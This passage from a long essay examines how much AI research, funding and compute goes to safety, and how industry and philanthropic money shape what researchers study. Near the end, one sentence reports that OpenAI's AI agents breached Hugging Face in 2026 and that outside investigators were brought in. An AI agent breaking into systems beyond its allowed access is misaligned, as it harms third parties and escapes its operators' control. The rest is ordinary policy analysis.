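The safety share of the conference papers also depends on whether disputed topics are counted. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, accounts for 657 of the 2,328 safety papers, and alignment training, which includes RLHF, accounts for 457. Without alignment training, the share for all years falls from 4.2 to 3.4 percent. Excluding interpretability too, on the view that it mainly helps people build better models, lowers it to 2.2 percent.

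Comparing different editions of the same count can also mislead. About 30 percent of ETO's 45,000 articles had American authors, which is roughly 13,500. In its newer data, for 2019 to 2024, ETO counts only 11,829 American articles. The new period drops an early year and adds a later one, so the number should have gone up. ETO probably changed its classifier or underlying data, so the lower count isn't good evidence of a decline in American safety research.

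Papers are a particularly poor guide to what companies do. Finke's *How Much of AI Labs’ Research Is Safety?* used a language model to judge, from titles alone, how much of the labs' research was about safety. It covered 59 research posts from OpenAI, 86 from Anthropic and 233 papers from Google DeepMind. The safety share was rising at OpenAI, rising slightly at DeepMind and clearly falling at Anthropic, which has the best reputation for safety of the three. One reader replied that Anthropic puts many of its safety posts on a separate site, which Finke had not searched.

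Another reader's more damaging objection was that the leading companies publish little of the research that improves their best models but are much more willing to publish safety research. Safety's share of published research is therefore likely to be higher than its true share, and a company could raise the published share just by keeping more of its capabilities research secret.

### Money

Money is the obvious unit for judging funders. The table lists the main philanthropic funders of AI safety and their funding in millions of dollars, as of August 2026.

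| Funder | Given in 2025 | Expected in 2026 | Basis of the 2026 figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | 400 | 1,000 | Estimate |
| Longview Philanthropy | 60 | 350 | First half of the year, doubled |
| OpenAI Foundation | 0 | 250 | Estimate from grants so far and plans for all causes |
| Macroscopic | 30 | 100 | A job advertisement |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund | 35 | 30 | Middle of an announced range of 20 to 40 |
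| Schmidt Sciences | 10 | 20 | Estimate |
| Lightcone Commons | 0 | 20 | Estimate |
| Manifund | 6 | 6 | First half of the year, doubled |
| BlueDot Impact | 0 | 4 | A plan to increase its grants tenfold |
| Total | 541 | 1,780 | |

Many of these numbers are rough. Longview, which mostly advises wealthy donors, reported a running total that rose by $177 million, from $89 million at the end of 2025 to $266 million in June 2026. The estimate for the year assumes that the second half will match the first. Coefficient Giving's $400 million for 2025 comes from its public grant lists, so it leaves out any unpublished grants. More than half of the 2026 total depends on the estimate for Coefficient Giving.

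Some of the money appears twice. Lightcone Commons gets its initial funding partly from Jaan Tallinn, who also funds the Survival and Flourishing Fund, and from Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient Giving's main donors. Coefficient Giving also funds BlueDot, which makes its own grants. Counting each dollar only once, either where it starts or where someone finally spends it, avoids this. The small funders hardly matter here, because dropping Lightcone Commons, Manifund and BlueDot altogether removes only $30 million. Overlap between Longview's donors and the other large funders could matter more.

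Another method is to add up individual grants and programmes whose funder, amount and year are known. A list of 79 of these, up to mid-2026, totals about $764 million. Philanthropies supplied about $415 million, governments $339 million and an industry fund $9 million. Annual government funding on this list overtook philanthropic funding around 2023, when Britain and then other countries began setting up safety institutes.

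But governments overtake philanthropy only because the list is incomplete. It includes $177 million from Coefficient Giving across all years, although the foundation's public grants came to about $400 million in 2025 alone, more than all the listed governments combined. Several of the government entries are also multi-year budgets, such as Canada's $36.5 million over five years. Governments fund much more safety work than they used to, but philanthropy probably still spent much more than they did in 2025.

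The list can also double count joint programmes. The UK institute's Alignment Project includes money from OpenAI, so anyone who counts the whole programme as government money must leave that contribution out of OpenAI's own spending.

Much of the money that funders label as AI safety does not pay for research. About $326 million of the $764 million went to field-building, which includes training programmes, new institutes and funds that make further grants. Only about $1 million is labelled as interpretability, though that is the largest safety topic at the conferences. Companies and universities evidently pay for most interpretability research from general budgets, which no list of safety grants would include.

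### One ratio worked through

The philanthropies in the table expect to give about $1.78 billion in 2026, while US private investment in AI was $285.9 billion in 2025, according to Stanford HAI. The first figure is 0.62 percent of the second, or $1 for safety for every $161 of investment. This ratio is easy to quote but has many problems.

The ratio compares money that funders expect to give in 2026 with money that investors put in during 2025. With 2025 figures for both, it is $541 million to $285.9 billion, or 0.19 percent, which is less than a third of the mixed-year ratio. Expected grants can also fail to arrive. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund gave at least $18.7 million to AI safety before the cryptocurrency exchange behind it collapsed, and some recipients had to return their grants. The investment figure also covers only the United States, while funders in the table can support work anywhere,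 and Macroscopic, for example, is Swiss.

The result is also not really a share, because private investment does not include grants. According to Our World in Data's *Annual private investment in artificial intelligence*, a similar series, which ends in 2023, leaves out grants, debt, government funding, and publicly traded companies, including what they spend on their own research. Stanford HAI's figure probably has much the same gaps. The safety money that belongs in such a total is investment in safety start-ups, such as the $50 million that the interpretability company Goodfire raised. Five such companies have raised a total of about $268 million over several years.

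Most private investment also pays for things other than research, such as data centres, sales staff and answering customers' questions. But the total omits research that Google and Microsoft pay for from their profits. It is therefore hard to say whether $285.9 billion is more or less than the world spends on AI research.

The $1.78 billion is certainly too low a figure for all safety work. The governments' $339 million, spread over three or four years, would add about $100 million a year. The companies' own safety research, which the philanthropic total leaves out, could easily add more than that.

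The share that goes to safety can look large or small depending on the total it is divided by. The $1.78 billion that these philanthropies expect to give to safety in 2026 equals 30 percent of US public spending on AI in 2024, which was about $5.9 billion. But OpenAI alone spent $8.6 billion on research in the first quarter of 2026, nearly five times that $1.78 billion. To calculate a proper share, one would divide everyone's spending on safety research by everyone's spending on AI research, for the same year and the same countries. Companies would first have to publish their safety spending.

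### Staff and compute

Counting staff would correct a bias in the money figures. Capabilities research often involves very large training runs, so it can cost far more per researcher than safety research. If a company has 100 safety researchers who use $1 million of compute each and 400 capabilities researchers who use $10 million each, safety gets 20 percent of the researchers but only 2.4 percent of the compute. There is no dependable public count of safety staff across the main companies. A useful count would have to measure hours, since many engineers work on both safety and capabilities.

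At least one company has published a figure for compute. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed that companies report how they divide their compute, and gave a snapshot from Anthropic's own systems. Safety work took about 6 percent of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*. A week is a short sample, and one large training run could change the share a lot. Anthropic also decided for itself which research counted as safety. It plans to let independent evaluators work inside the company and monitor such figures.

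Even 6 percent could be a large sum. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* puts the company's spending on compute and infrastructure at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. If half of that was for research and development, and the week in July was typical, safety work used about $300 million of compute in the quarter, or $1.2 billion a year. The yearly figure would be $600 million if research and development took a quarter of the spending, and $1.8 billion if it took three-quarters. So Anthropic alone may spend as much on compute for safety as all the philanthropies in the table expect to give to AI safety in 2026.

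In August 2026, OpenAI said that new safety monitoring added about 20 percent to its compute costs, according to *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* (Constantin, 2026). Monitoring therefore uses 20 units of compute for every 100 spent on the work being monitored, or about a sixth of the combined total. This is a real cost of safety, but it is mostly an operating cost rather than research. It is also unrelated to OpenAI's 2023 promise to give 20 percent of its compute to a safety research team. OpenAI's 20 percent and Anthropic's 6 percent are not comparable because they measure different activities against different totals.

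Dean and Larsen describe how a company could produce figures that outsiders might trust. It would log every job on its machines, recording the chip-hours used, the type of chip, the person or program that started the job, and the code or data involved. It would convert the chip-hours into a common unit, since a new chip does much more work in an hour than an old one. People and AI systems would then sort the jobs into capabilities and other work, and an outside auditor would check the result. The company would also publish descriptions of perhaps 30 projects that it had classed as non-capabilities research. It would choose these at random, with larger projects more likely to be picked, so passing off a big capabilities project as other research would be risky.

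In one invented example, a company uses 64 percent of its compute for capabilities research, 4 percent for other research, 4 percent for classifiers that detect misuse, and 21 percent for serving customers, and the remaining 7 percent is idle. If all the other research is about safety, the company could truthfully report a safety share of 4 percent of its compute, 6 percent of its research compute, or, if it also counts the classifiers, 8 percent of its compute.

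They think strong auditing could keep the error to about 6 percent even if the company tried to cheat. That would be good enough to check whether a company had cut capabilities research from 66 percent of its compute to 20 percent, the kind of change they have in mind. But if the error is six percentage points of all compute, it is larger than the entire safety share in their example. To tell whether safety research had gone from 4 to 5 percent, an auditor would have to examine the safety projects one by one.

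### Whether a low share shows neglect

On most of these measures, safety gets a small share. To prove that the field neglects safety, people also need to show that the right share is higher and that more money would buy useful research. Those who hold this view often treat the small share alone as proof.

The right amount to spend on safety depends on what the next dollar would achieve. Suppose another $100 million of safety research would reduce the chance of a catastrophe by one hundredth of a percentage point. That research is worth funding if the catastrophe would do more than $1 trillion of damage, whether safety already gets 0.6 percent of the money or 6 percent. Someone who thinks advanced AI could kill everyone will therefore want far more safety research than someone who expects only ordinary product failures, even if they agree on every figure above.

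A small share is still some evidence that safety research needs more money. Researchers tend to do the most promising projects first, so a field with little money probably has good projects left to fund. Rapid capabilities research also leaves less time to solve safety problems before they matter. But safety research might need only a small share because it is cheaper, and some of it can't start until there are more capable models to study.

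Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, builds an economic model in which an AI company divides its compute among capabilities research, safety research and customers. A regulator tries to reduce the risk of catastrophe while limiting both the loss to customers and the delay to new capabilities. If the extra compute for safety comes from customers, new capabilities arrive on the same dates as before. If it comes from capabilities research, they arrive later, so safety researchers have more time before each one, but the world also spends longer at each level of risk and customers wait longer for better models. Which source causes less overall loss depends largely on how much customers would gain from the finished technology.

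With Gan's baseline numbers, moving compute from customers to safety research, and moving relatively more of it early on, cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75 to 51 percent. If the starting danger is lower, it cuts the probability from 25 to 14 percent. These results are not forecasts, because they depend on assumptions about how quickly safety research reduces risk, which nobody has measured well. The finding that the best share changes over time seems more robust. A share that is too low today might be about right in five years, or the reverse.

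Shares also measure effort, not success. One reader of Finke's article argued that none of the companies' safety research could prevent human extinction, and that the world would be slightly safer without their safety teams because the companies would be easier to shut down. That view is extreme, but even a safety share of 50 percent would not reassure someone who holds it.

It is also unclear whether safety research is short of money or of good projects. The UK institute funded only 60 of its more than 800 applications, but it rejected about 700 on their merits before the final round, so a bigger budget might not have led it to fund many more. Coefficient Giving finds most of its grants through its own research instead of waiting for applications, which it would have less need to do if it received plenty of excellent proposals.

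People who can judge proposals may be scarcer than money or compute. Coefficient Giving has about 70 staff for an expected $1 billion of AI safety grants, or about $14 million per person. The OpenAI Foundation has two people for an expected $250 million. If philanthropic giving more than triples in a year, much of the new money may go to organisations that are already large enough to take it.

The position inside companies is probably different. Safety researchers at DeepMind told Finke that it had become harder to get resources or permission to publish. This account is second-hand and concerns one company, but it is plausible because safety researchers have to compete with product teams for machines. They need a larger share of the company's own compute, so a grant to a university would not help them. It is up to the company's managers to provide that compute and its investors to ask for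 it.

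## How to tell whether funding changes what researchers study

A company can tell its own staff what to study, but university researchers mostly choose their own topics, even when a company funds them. This makes it harder to tell how the money affects their choices. Suppose a chatbot company gives grants to twenty professors, and fifteen of them publish papers on how to stop users from tricking chatbots into breaking their rules. The professors may have taken up the topic to win the grants (influence), or the company may have picked them because they already worked on it (selection). The number of funded papers would be the same in either case, so counting them can't distinguish influence from selection.

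What professors do after a company withdraws its funding can show whether the money changed what they study. Those who changed topic for the money would probably go back to their old topics, while those who already worked on the funded topic would carry on with less money or with another funder's.

### Evidence that would separate influence from selection

The simplest test compares researchers' topics before and after their first grant with the topics of similar researchers who never had one. This test is weak because researchers who have already decided to change topic are more likely to apply.

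Shortlisted applicants who were turned down make a better comparison. The UK's AI Security Institute rejected 41 of the applications it shortlisted in 2026. If those teams went on to do much the same research with other money, the institute was mostly selecting work that would have happened anyway. If they dropped it, the grants made a difference. Even this test would miss some influence, since the institute's staff had already altered some of the rejected proposals. The winners may also have been better to begin with, so a lottery among the finalists would give a more reliable result.

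Unplanned funding losses can also help show whether funding changes what researchers study. When the FTX Future Fund collapsed in 2022, some AI safety researchers lost grants for reasons unrelated to their work. One could check how many of them changed topic, accounting for those who got replacement funding from other donors.

The main studies of company money in AI use none of these designs. The earlier ones mostly counted researchers' financial ties to companies. In *The Grey Hoodie Project*, Abdalla and Abdalla (2020) looked up 267 computer science professors at MIT, Stanford, Berkeley and Toronto. Of the 149 whose funding they could establish, 77, or 52 percent, had at some time received money from one of 14 large technology companies. Because the funding of the other 118 is unknown, the share among all 267 could be anywhere from 29 to 73 percent.

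Among professors who had published on AI ethics, the figure was 19 out of 33, or 58 percent. Among the other professors, it was 58 out of 116, or 50 percent. Chance could easily produce a gap this large in such a small group. The count also includes awards from any point in a career, so some of the money may have arrived after the research it supposedly affected.

In *The Growing Influence of Industry in AI Research* (2023), Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson described companies' growing control over the computing power, data and skilled people that AI research needs. This control is a reason to expect companies to influence what researchers study, but it isn't a measure of that influence.

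### The same drugs with different sponsors

Medicine has much better evidence. Scientific American's *Industry-sponsored drug trials more likely to report positive results* describes an analysis in which 85 percent of industry-funded trials had positive outcomes, against 50 percent of government-funded ones. But some of the gap is due to selection, because the industry's trials tended to come later in a drug's development, when the weakest drugs had already dropped out.

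Oostrom (2024), in *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, collected trials of antidepressants and antipsychotics in which different sponsors had tested exactly the same drugs against each other. Wyeth, for example, made the antidepressant Effexor and paid for 14 trials comparing it with Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of the three trials that others funded.

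Across her whole sample, a drug looked 49 percent more effective when its maker sponsored the trial. The sponsored trials were similar to the others in length, dosage and patients, as far as she could observe. Most of the difference arose because trials that made the sponsor's drug look good were more likely to be published. The effect shrank after 2005, when leading medical journals began requiring researchers to register trials in advance.

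Oostrom held the research question fixed, so she measured sponsors' effect on published results, not their effect on the choice of topic. Her method could still work for part of AI research. Several teams with different funders could run the same safety test on the same model, and anyone could compare their results. Unpublished results would be harder to find, since AI has no general register of planned safety experiments. AI researchers also often disagree about what a safety test measures, whereas psychiatric trials share standard measures of improvement.

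### Selective funding

Holman and Bruner argue in *Experimentation by industrial selection* that industry money can bias a scientific community without corrupting any individual, if scientists use different methods and advance on merit. For example, drug companies once funded heart researchers whose methods tended to show that drugs for irregular heartbeat were safe and effective. Those researchers published more and rose in the profession, and their methods spread.

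Funding can change what a field studies even if every researcher keeps using the method they honestly prefer. Suppose 100 laboratories study how chatbots affect people. Half run experiments lasting an hour, and half follow users for a year. Each publishes two papers a year, and a grant doubles that. A company funds 25 of the laboratories that run short experiments, which are less likely to find harms that build up slowly. Short experiments then account for 150 of the 250 papers a year, or 60 percent. If universities fill new posts in proportion to papers, 60 of the next 100 laboratories will run short experiments. If the company funds 30 of those 60, the share of papers rises to 69 percent.

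If a funder could foresee which methods or topics would grow because of its funding, it shares responsibility for that growth, even if it never asked anyone to change topic. This applies to philanthropies that fund safety research as much as to companies.

The best data on selective funding near AI come from research on social media. In *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research*, Bak-Coleman, West and colleagues (2026) examined 295 articles by 1,210 authors in *Science*, *Nature*, *PNAS* and related journals. They checked whether each author had recently received funding from, collaborated with or worked for Meta, X, Google or Microsoft. Only 21 percent of authors had such ties, but 49 percent of the articles had at least one author who did. Readers could have learned of a tie from only 20 percent of the articles.

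The researchers added up the years for which each company had funded or worked with each author, and the top tenth of authors accounted for 79 percent of the total. Articles on how users share misinformation had more company ties than expected by chance, while articles on the dynamics of the platforms themselves had fewer.

This fits the suspicion that companies prefer research on users' behaviour to research on their products. But Bak-Coleman and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the ties changed scientists' priorities or the companies chose scientists whose priorities already suited them. They also covered only prestigious journals and very broad topics. On the other hand, they probably missed many ties, since public records revealed only 14 percent of the years of company funding they found in journal editors' CVs.

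Poor disclosure affects AI as well. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), a reply to arguments for delaying regulation, reports that five of a policy article's 17 authors had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

*Big Tech-Funded AI Papers Have Higher Citation Impact* (Gnewuch, Ruas and two colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent study of funding in AI research. It covers about 49,800 papers from ten AI conferences and identifies their funders from the acknowledgements. The share with company funding rose from 4 percent in 2016 to 11 percent in 2020, then fell to 9 percent in 2022, the last year covered. Company-funded papers had a median of 86 citations, compared with 44 for papers with only other funding and 10 for papers with none.

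Some of the study's other figures overstate the link between funding and citations. It reports that 12 percent of company-funded papers had high citation impact, against 4 percent of papers with other funding. Those percentages match each group's h-index divided by its number of papers. The h-index is the largest number *h* such that *h* papers have at least *h* citations each. It grows more slowly than the number of papers, so this division inflates the result for the smaller, company-funded group relative to the larger one. The study also reports a correlation of 0.133 between funding type and citations and treats it as 13.3 percent of the variance. The usual calculation squares the correlation, which gives 1.8 percent.

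Gnewuch and Ruas found that company-funded papers, papers with other funding and unfunded papers all cite their own group more than average. They call company-funded research insular for this reason, although the tendency was weakest in that group. The study's closest measure of topic is a count of the academic fields that papers cite. The ten most-cited fields received 77 percent of citations from company-funded papers, 75 percent from papers with other funding and 72 percent from unfunded papers. Any effect of company money on what AI researchers study is barely visible in these figures, which are too coarse to show a shift from one kind of safety research to another.

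### The price of a method

Funding can also determine which methods researchers use, and therefore which questions they can ask. In *Studying People to Study AI*, Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026) surveyed 93 AI safety and ethics researchers and interviewed 17 to find out why so few in the field collect data directly from people, for example through experiments or interviews. Respondents rated how much each obstacle had affected them, from 0 to 4. Lack of time averaged 2.6, lack of funding 2.3 and lack of participants 1.8.

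One interviewee had a complete plan for a neuroscience study of people using AI but lost a major grant and couldn't pay the estimated $300,000. Another estimated that a computational paper costs under $1,000. At those prices, one human study would cost as much as more than 300 computational papers. A funder that judges its grants by the number of publications will favour computational work, whatever it thinks about the topic.

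The wording of a call for proposals may have a similar effect. Bo and colleagues argue that calls built around technical topics discourage people from proposing human studies, citing the UK institute's Alignment Project and an earlier OpenAI grant programme. Researchers who never apply don't appear in the funder's records, so comparing funded and rejected applicants would miss this influence.

The interviews are some of the more direct evidence of influence in AI, because they include people who wanted to do one kind of research and could not afford it. However, most participants came through a single conference, those who agreed to interviews were probably already sympathetic to human studies, and few worked in industry. Each of the two cost figures comes from one person. Several researchers also faced pressure unrelated to money, because their supervisors opposed human studies. One doctoral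 student planned to fit the topics that mattered to them into a thesis that still looked like ordinary AI research, so anyone classifying it by title would misclassify it.

### Control of data and models

A company can also shape research without paying for it, by deciding who may see its data. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (Bak-Coleman, O'Connor and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples, though it argues from cases and contains no new dataset. In one collaboration, Meta agreed to give four laboratories data about teenage users but did not let them ask which posts the teenagers had seen. The laboratories can study how long teenagers spend on the platform, for instance, but not whether particular posts harm them. X told some researchers to delete the data they had already collected or pay $42,000 a month.

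When a platform closes its data to researchers, it creates a good natural experiment. If research on that platform then falls while research on other platforms continues as before, lack of access is the likely reason.

AI companies hold similar data, including records of what people ask their models and how the models respond. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025) suspect that this affects which dangers get studied. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, they compared papers from five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) with papers from six American universities, from January 2020 to March 2025. With a language model's help, they picked out 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from 9,439 on generative AI, which produces text or images.

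The companies' safety research mostly covered the stages before a product's release, such as alignment and testing. Research on bias came largely from universities. The team also searched titles and abstracts for words related to risky uses and problems, including medicine, finance, misinformation and persuasion. About 4 percent of company papers and 6 percent of university papers matched.

That gap comes almost entirely from two subjects, medicine and misinformation. With credit for joint papers divided between them, universities had 3,578 papers, including 53 on medicine and 53 on misinformation. Companies had 1,527, including 9 on medicine and 8 on misinformation. Without those two subjects, the shares are about 3.5 percent for companies and 3.2 percent for universities. As a proportion of their output, companies published about twice as much as universities on accuracy, which includes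 invented answers and coding errors.

Ordinary differences between employers could explain this. A company that sells a coding assistant wants to know about coding errors, and a university with a hospital has doctors who want to study medicine. Companies also may not be alone in focusing on the period before release. In a rough check with two language models, Strauss and colleagues found that only 15 to 35 percent of testing papers dealt substantially with products in use, with a similar split at companies and universities. The comparison is also between employers, not funders, and many university researchers take company money.

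Lack of access to usage data is still a plausible reason so few people anywhere study AI products in use. It would hold back universities directly. Companies have the data, but they may prefer not to publish what they find.

### Hiring

When a company hires a researcher, its managers can assign a topic instead of having to influence the researcher's choice. Gnewuch and Ruas cite earlier research which found that a quarter of AI researchers at five leading institutions moved to industry. Chesterman and Loy (2026) argue in *Research Integrity and Academic Authority in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* that the centre of AI research has moved from universities to private laboratories, which have better access to data, compute and engineers.

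One could follow the same researchers from job to job and see whether their topics change. This would remove differences between people but not all selection, since many researchers change jobs in order to change topics. A company that hires a safety researcher to do the same work with more compute may have changed only the amount of research. If it moves that researcher to product work a year later, that is much clearer evidence that it influences what the researcher studies.

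Some people later return to universities, where they review papers and choose students. In the social media study, 34 percent of academic editors had company ties, compared with 21 percent of authors. Prominent researchers may attract both editorships and company money, so these figures don't show that the ties affected any decision.

### Review before publication

Leaked documents can show influence directly. Google told some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone", according to documents that Abdalla and Abdalla cite, and required them to consult policy and public relations staff on certain topics. Four people at Meta gave the US Congress documents to support their claim that the company had hidden research on risks to children. They also said Meta's lawyers had advised researchers not to collect sensitive data. Meta replied that any deletions would have been to protect children's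 privacy.

Advice not to collect data changes what researchers study. If they are instead ordered not to publish, other people don't learn what they found. Either can make a danger look less serious than it is. Leaks about these practices come from the worst cases or the angriest employees, so they can't show how common the practices are.

Companies can also choose the standard of proof. Bak-Coleman and colleagues point out that Meta's researchers once accepted a 10 percent chance of a false positive when they tested whether Facebook improved well-being. A later study of the 2020 US election by Meta and academics used a stricter standard. People who left the platform were 2.6 percent less likely to vote for Donald Trump, and the probability of a result that large by chance was 1.5 percent. Correcting for the number of tests raised that probability to 7.6 percent, so the team treated the effect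 as not significant. Such corrections are good practice, but Bak-Coleman and colleagues object that researchers did not apply the same standard to benefits.

The number of published AI papers fell between 2023 and 2024, most steeply at Google DeepMind. Strauss and colleagues mention reports that DeepMind was holding papers back for competitive reasons, but they think its shift towards products also contributed.

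### Research on other causes of a harm

In 1954, American tobacco companies promised in more than 400 newspapers to cooperate with those who protected public health. By 1986, the research council they set up had paid out more than $130 million and supported nearly 2,600 papers. According to Abdalla and Abdalla, most of its money went to research unrelated to the effects of smoking. Lawyers often controlled which projects were funded, and they refused proposals that accepted that smoking was dangerous. The council did fund research on other possible causes of lung cancer, such as keeping birds as pets.

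*Industrial Distraction* (O'Connor and Freeborn, 2025) analyses how industry-funded research can be accurate and of high quality and still mislead people about what matters. Coca-Cola, for example, paid for research on exercise and weight. Exercise does affect health, but someone who reads a lot about it and little about sugar may reasonably conclude that sugar is a minor problem.

An AI company could do the same by paying for studies of careless users but none of its own product's design. It is much harder to say whether existing AI research is a distraction, because that requires knowing which danger is greater. Scientists know that smoking is more dangerous than birds, but they disagree about which dangers of AI are greater. Strauss and colleagues believe that concern about human extinction, along with commercial motives, has drawn companies away from harms that are already happening.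 Someone who thinks extinction is a real possibility could make the same complaint about research on minor product faults.

The tobacco comparison fails in other ways too. Lawsuits forced the tobacco companies to release documents that proved their intentions. Abdalla and Abdalla have no such documents for technology companies and do not claim to prove intent. They also accept that most people think technology companies have done more good than harm. Proof that smoking caused cancer could only hurt a tobacco company. But an AI company can profit from some safety research, because a model that ignores instructions is hard to sell.

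Independent research may be harder on AI than on tobacco. An outsider who wants to know how millions of people use a chatbot usually needs the developer's help, whereas scientists could study smokers without asking the tobacco companies.

### Safety research that only companies could do

Company money has also paid for safety research that nobody else could have done. In 2025, Anthropic described how people had used its model Claude to commit recruitment fraud, write malware and run networks of political accounts on social media. Outsiders could not have learned this by testing the model, because the evidence was in other people's conversations. Some experiments on how training changes the most capable models likewise require the models' internal numbers and a lot of compute.

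The overall figures from Strauss and colleagues also favor the companies. Safety and reliability made up 16 percent of company papers, against 12 percent at the universities. Companies publish their capabilities research selectively, so the true gap is probably smaller and could be reversed. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. OpenAI's total excludes the roughly 13,000 citations of its best-known paper on training models with human feedback, although not everyone would count that paper as safety research.

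Citations are a poor measure of how much the research reduces danger, and companies' safety work has also had gaps. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (2024) covers 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. None was specifically about risks from AI systems interacting with each other.

These achievements depended on access at least as much as on money. A company could let outsiders study its models and records without choosing their topics or paying their salaries. Strauss and colleagues propose giving approved academics limited samples of usage data, accredited auditors more data under confidentiality agreements, and regulators the power to demand the rest. Companies would be reluctant to share records that could be used against them in court, so the proposal includes some legal protection for those that do. The proposal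 would also make the effect of funding easier to measure, because researchers with and without company money could work from the same data.

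## What philanthropies decide when they fund AI research

A foundation that wants AI to be safer has to decide whether to fund a company that builds AI or only people outside such companies. The company has the best models and the most computing power, so a grant may bring the foundation closer to the decisions that matter. But the company can spend the grant on capabilities research, or spend it on safety and move money it would have spent on safety to capabilities. Outside researchers have less access but are freer to criticise.

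### Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI

In March 2017, Open Philanthropy, the foundation now called Coefficient Giving, published its reasons for recommending a $30 million grant to OpenAI, at $10 million a year. OpenAI, then a nonprofit, had approached the foundation about money for safety research, and the foundation proposed general support instead, which OpenAI could spend on anything. Open Philanthropy (2017) acknowledged that most of OpenAI's work was advancing technical AI research.

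Holden Karnofsky, the foundation's executive director, would join OpenAI's board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other director. The foundation expected to gain more from this partnership than from anything OpenAI did with the money. Karnofsky planned to visit about once a week and to argue for alignment research, analysis of future policy problems and high-quality basic research.

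The foundation thought that a few leading organisations would matter enormously if AI transformed the world within 20 years. Its technical advisers helped it identify OpenAI and DeepMind as the best candidates. It hoped that a close partnership would increase safety research inside OpenAI, and that safety would become a more respectable career elsewhere too. Because it found long-range prediction so difficult, it preferred to stay able to respond to many possible futures rather than bet on one line of research.

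OpenAI had at first emphasised distributing AI widely, while the foundation thought some breakthroughs might have to stay secret to prevent misuse. By 2017 the foundation no longer saw a clear disagreement, though it expected new ones.

Open Philanthropy's grant to OpenAI was very large for its time. Hoffman (2017), in *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, wrote that it was larger than all the foundation's other AI safety grants combined. Open Philanthropy anticipated that the sum might surprise readers and explained that it was willing to spend a lot for a small chance of a very large effect.

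### Whether the board seat gave the foundation influence

Open Philanthropy planned to ask later whether its partnership with OpenAI had changed what OpenAI did or what the foundation thought, whether OpenAI was still one of the few leading groups, and whether the foundation still agreed with OpenAI's leaders about the risks. OpenAI is plainly still one of those groups. It is much harder to say whether the partnership changed OpenAI's actions or the foundation's thinking.

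An anonymous contributor to *What happened to the OpenPhil OpenAI board seat?*, a discussion on an online effective altruism forum, says in general terms that Karnofsky raised safety and governance concerns and encouraged the other leaders to spend time on them. (Effective altruism is a movement that tries to direct money and careers to where they will do the most good.) The contributor adds that it is hard to establish what any one director changed, and that there may be legal limits on what people can share.

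OpenAI produced important alignment research in those years. Paul Christiano led it from 2017 to 2021 and contributed foundational work on RLHF, the method of training models on people's ratings. But he already worked at OpenAI when the foundation made its grant, so his research is poor evidence that the board seat changed anything. Even if Karnofsky got OpenAI to do more alignment research, some of it, including RLHF, helped OpenAI build better products.

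The lack of a visible success is weaker evidence against the grant than it may seem. If one such grant in ten changes a company's course, and outsiders would hear about half of those successes, then someone who has heard of none should lower their estimate that this grant worked from 10 percent to about 5 percent. But a foundation can defend almost any failed bet this way, so it needs to state beforehand what result would count against the bet. Open Philanthropy's three questions did not specify such a result.

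It is clearer that the foundation had little financial leverage. Open Philanthropy wrote that OpenAI had significant other sources of money, and the forum contributor recalls that OpenAI's invitation was friendly and that the foundation was free to decline. If that is right, OpenAI would probably have existed without the grant, and critics can't blame the foundation for creating it. But then Karnofsky also couldn't influence OpenAI by threatening to withdraw the money, and had only one vote and his ability to persuade.

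Hoffman argued that if the money was not important to OpenAI, OpenAI must have wanted the support of a major safety funder. This seems plausible, but the effect of that support can be measured only in part, since nobody knows how many safety-minded researchers joined OpenAI because Open Philanthropy had endorsed it. The endorsement was probably harder to replace than the $30 million, though, because few other funders could have given it.

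The case therefore offers little support for paying for influence, at least through general support and a single board seat. Philanthropies could also hardly do the same at a leading company now, because $30 million would cover less than eight hours of research at the rate OpenAI was spending in early 2026.

Grants for work outside AI companies may now achieve more. Coefficient Giving funds Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies AI safety, with a $36 million grant. In 2026, OpenAI's AI agents breached Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, and OpenAI brought in Redwood and one other organisation to investigate, according to *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026). The grant cost roughly as much as the board seat and helped sustain a team with the skills to examine a serious failure at OpenAI. However, Redwood needed OpenAI's invitation to investigate,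 and a company can refuse to give one.

### Choosing topics, including those that help capabilities

A foundation that funds outside research usually names the topics it wants studied, and companies would fund some of that research anyway. Suppose a foundation has $10 million to spend on one of two topics. Without it, companies would have paid for 80 percent of the work it could fund on the first topic and 10 percent on the second. Its money would therefore add $2 million of research on the first topic or $9 million on the second. It should choose the first only if research there is at least four and a half times as valuable per dollar.

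*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* tries to predict which topics companies will neglect, so that governments and philanthropists can support work on those topics. The paper also advises funders to ask how promising an approach is and which institutions suit it best. Universities, for example, may suit interpretability research. The paper found no company research on dangers from AI systems interacting with each other, so that topic would be a good candidate for a call for proposals.

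Funders get little feedback on such choices. *AI extreme risk mitigation philanthropic sector*, an academic survey of donors who fund work on extreme AI risks, notes that some of these risks may appear only in the future, so donors cannot yet learn which strategies work. It also finds that these donors focus unusually heavily on technical problems rather than social ones.

*Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* recommends more reluctance to fund research that does harm as well as good. A foundation that refused every project that might improve capabilities would lose some of the best safety research. It seems better to decide how reluctant to be by asking what would happen without the grant. If five companies are already working on a faster training method, a grant that contributes to it speeds up its arrival by perhaps a few weeks, and the safety results might never appear without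 the grant. If nobody else is working on the method, the grant could speed up capabilities a great deal.

The foundation can also fund only part of the work. It might pay the Stanford team that studies optimisers to test whether their method makes training more predictable, and leave the tests of speed to others. This would not always be possible, because the same experiment may answer both questions. When the foundation gives general support, as in the 2017 grant, it leaves this choice entirely to the recipient.

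### Conflicts of interest
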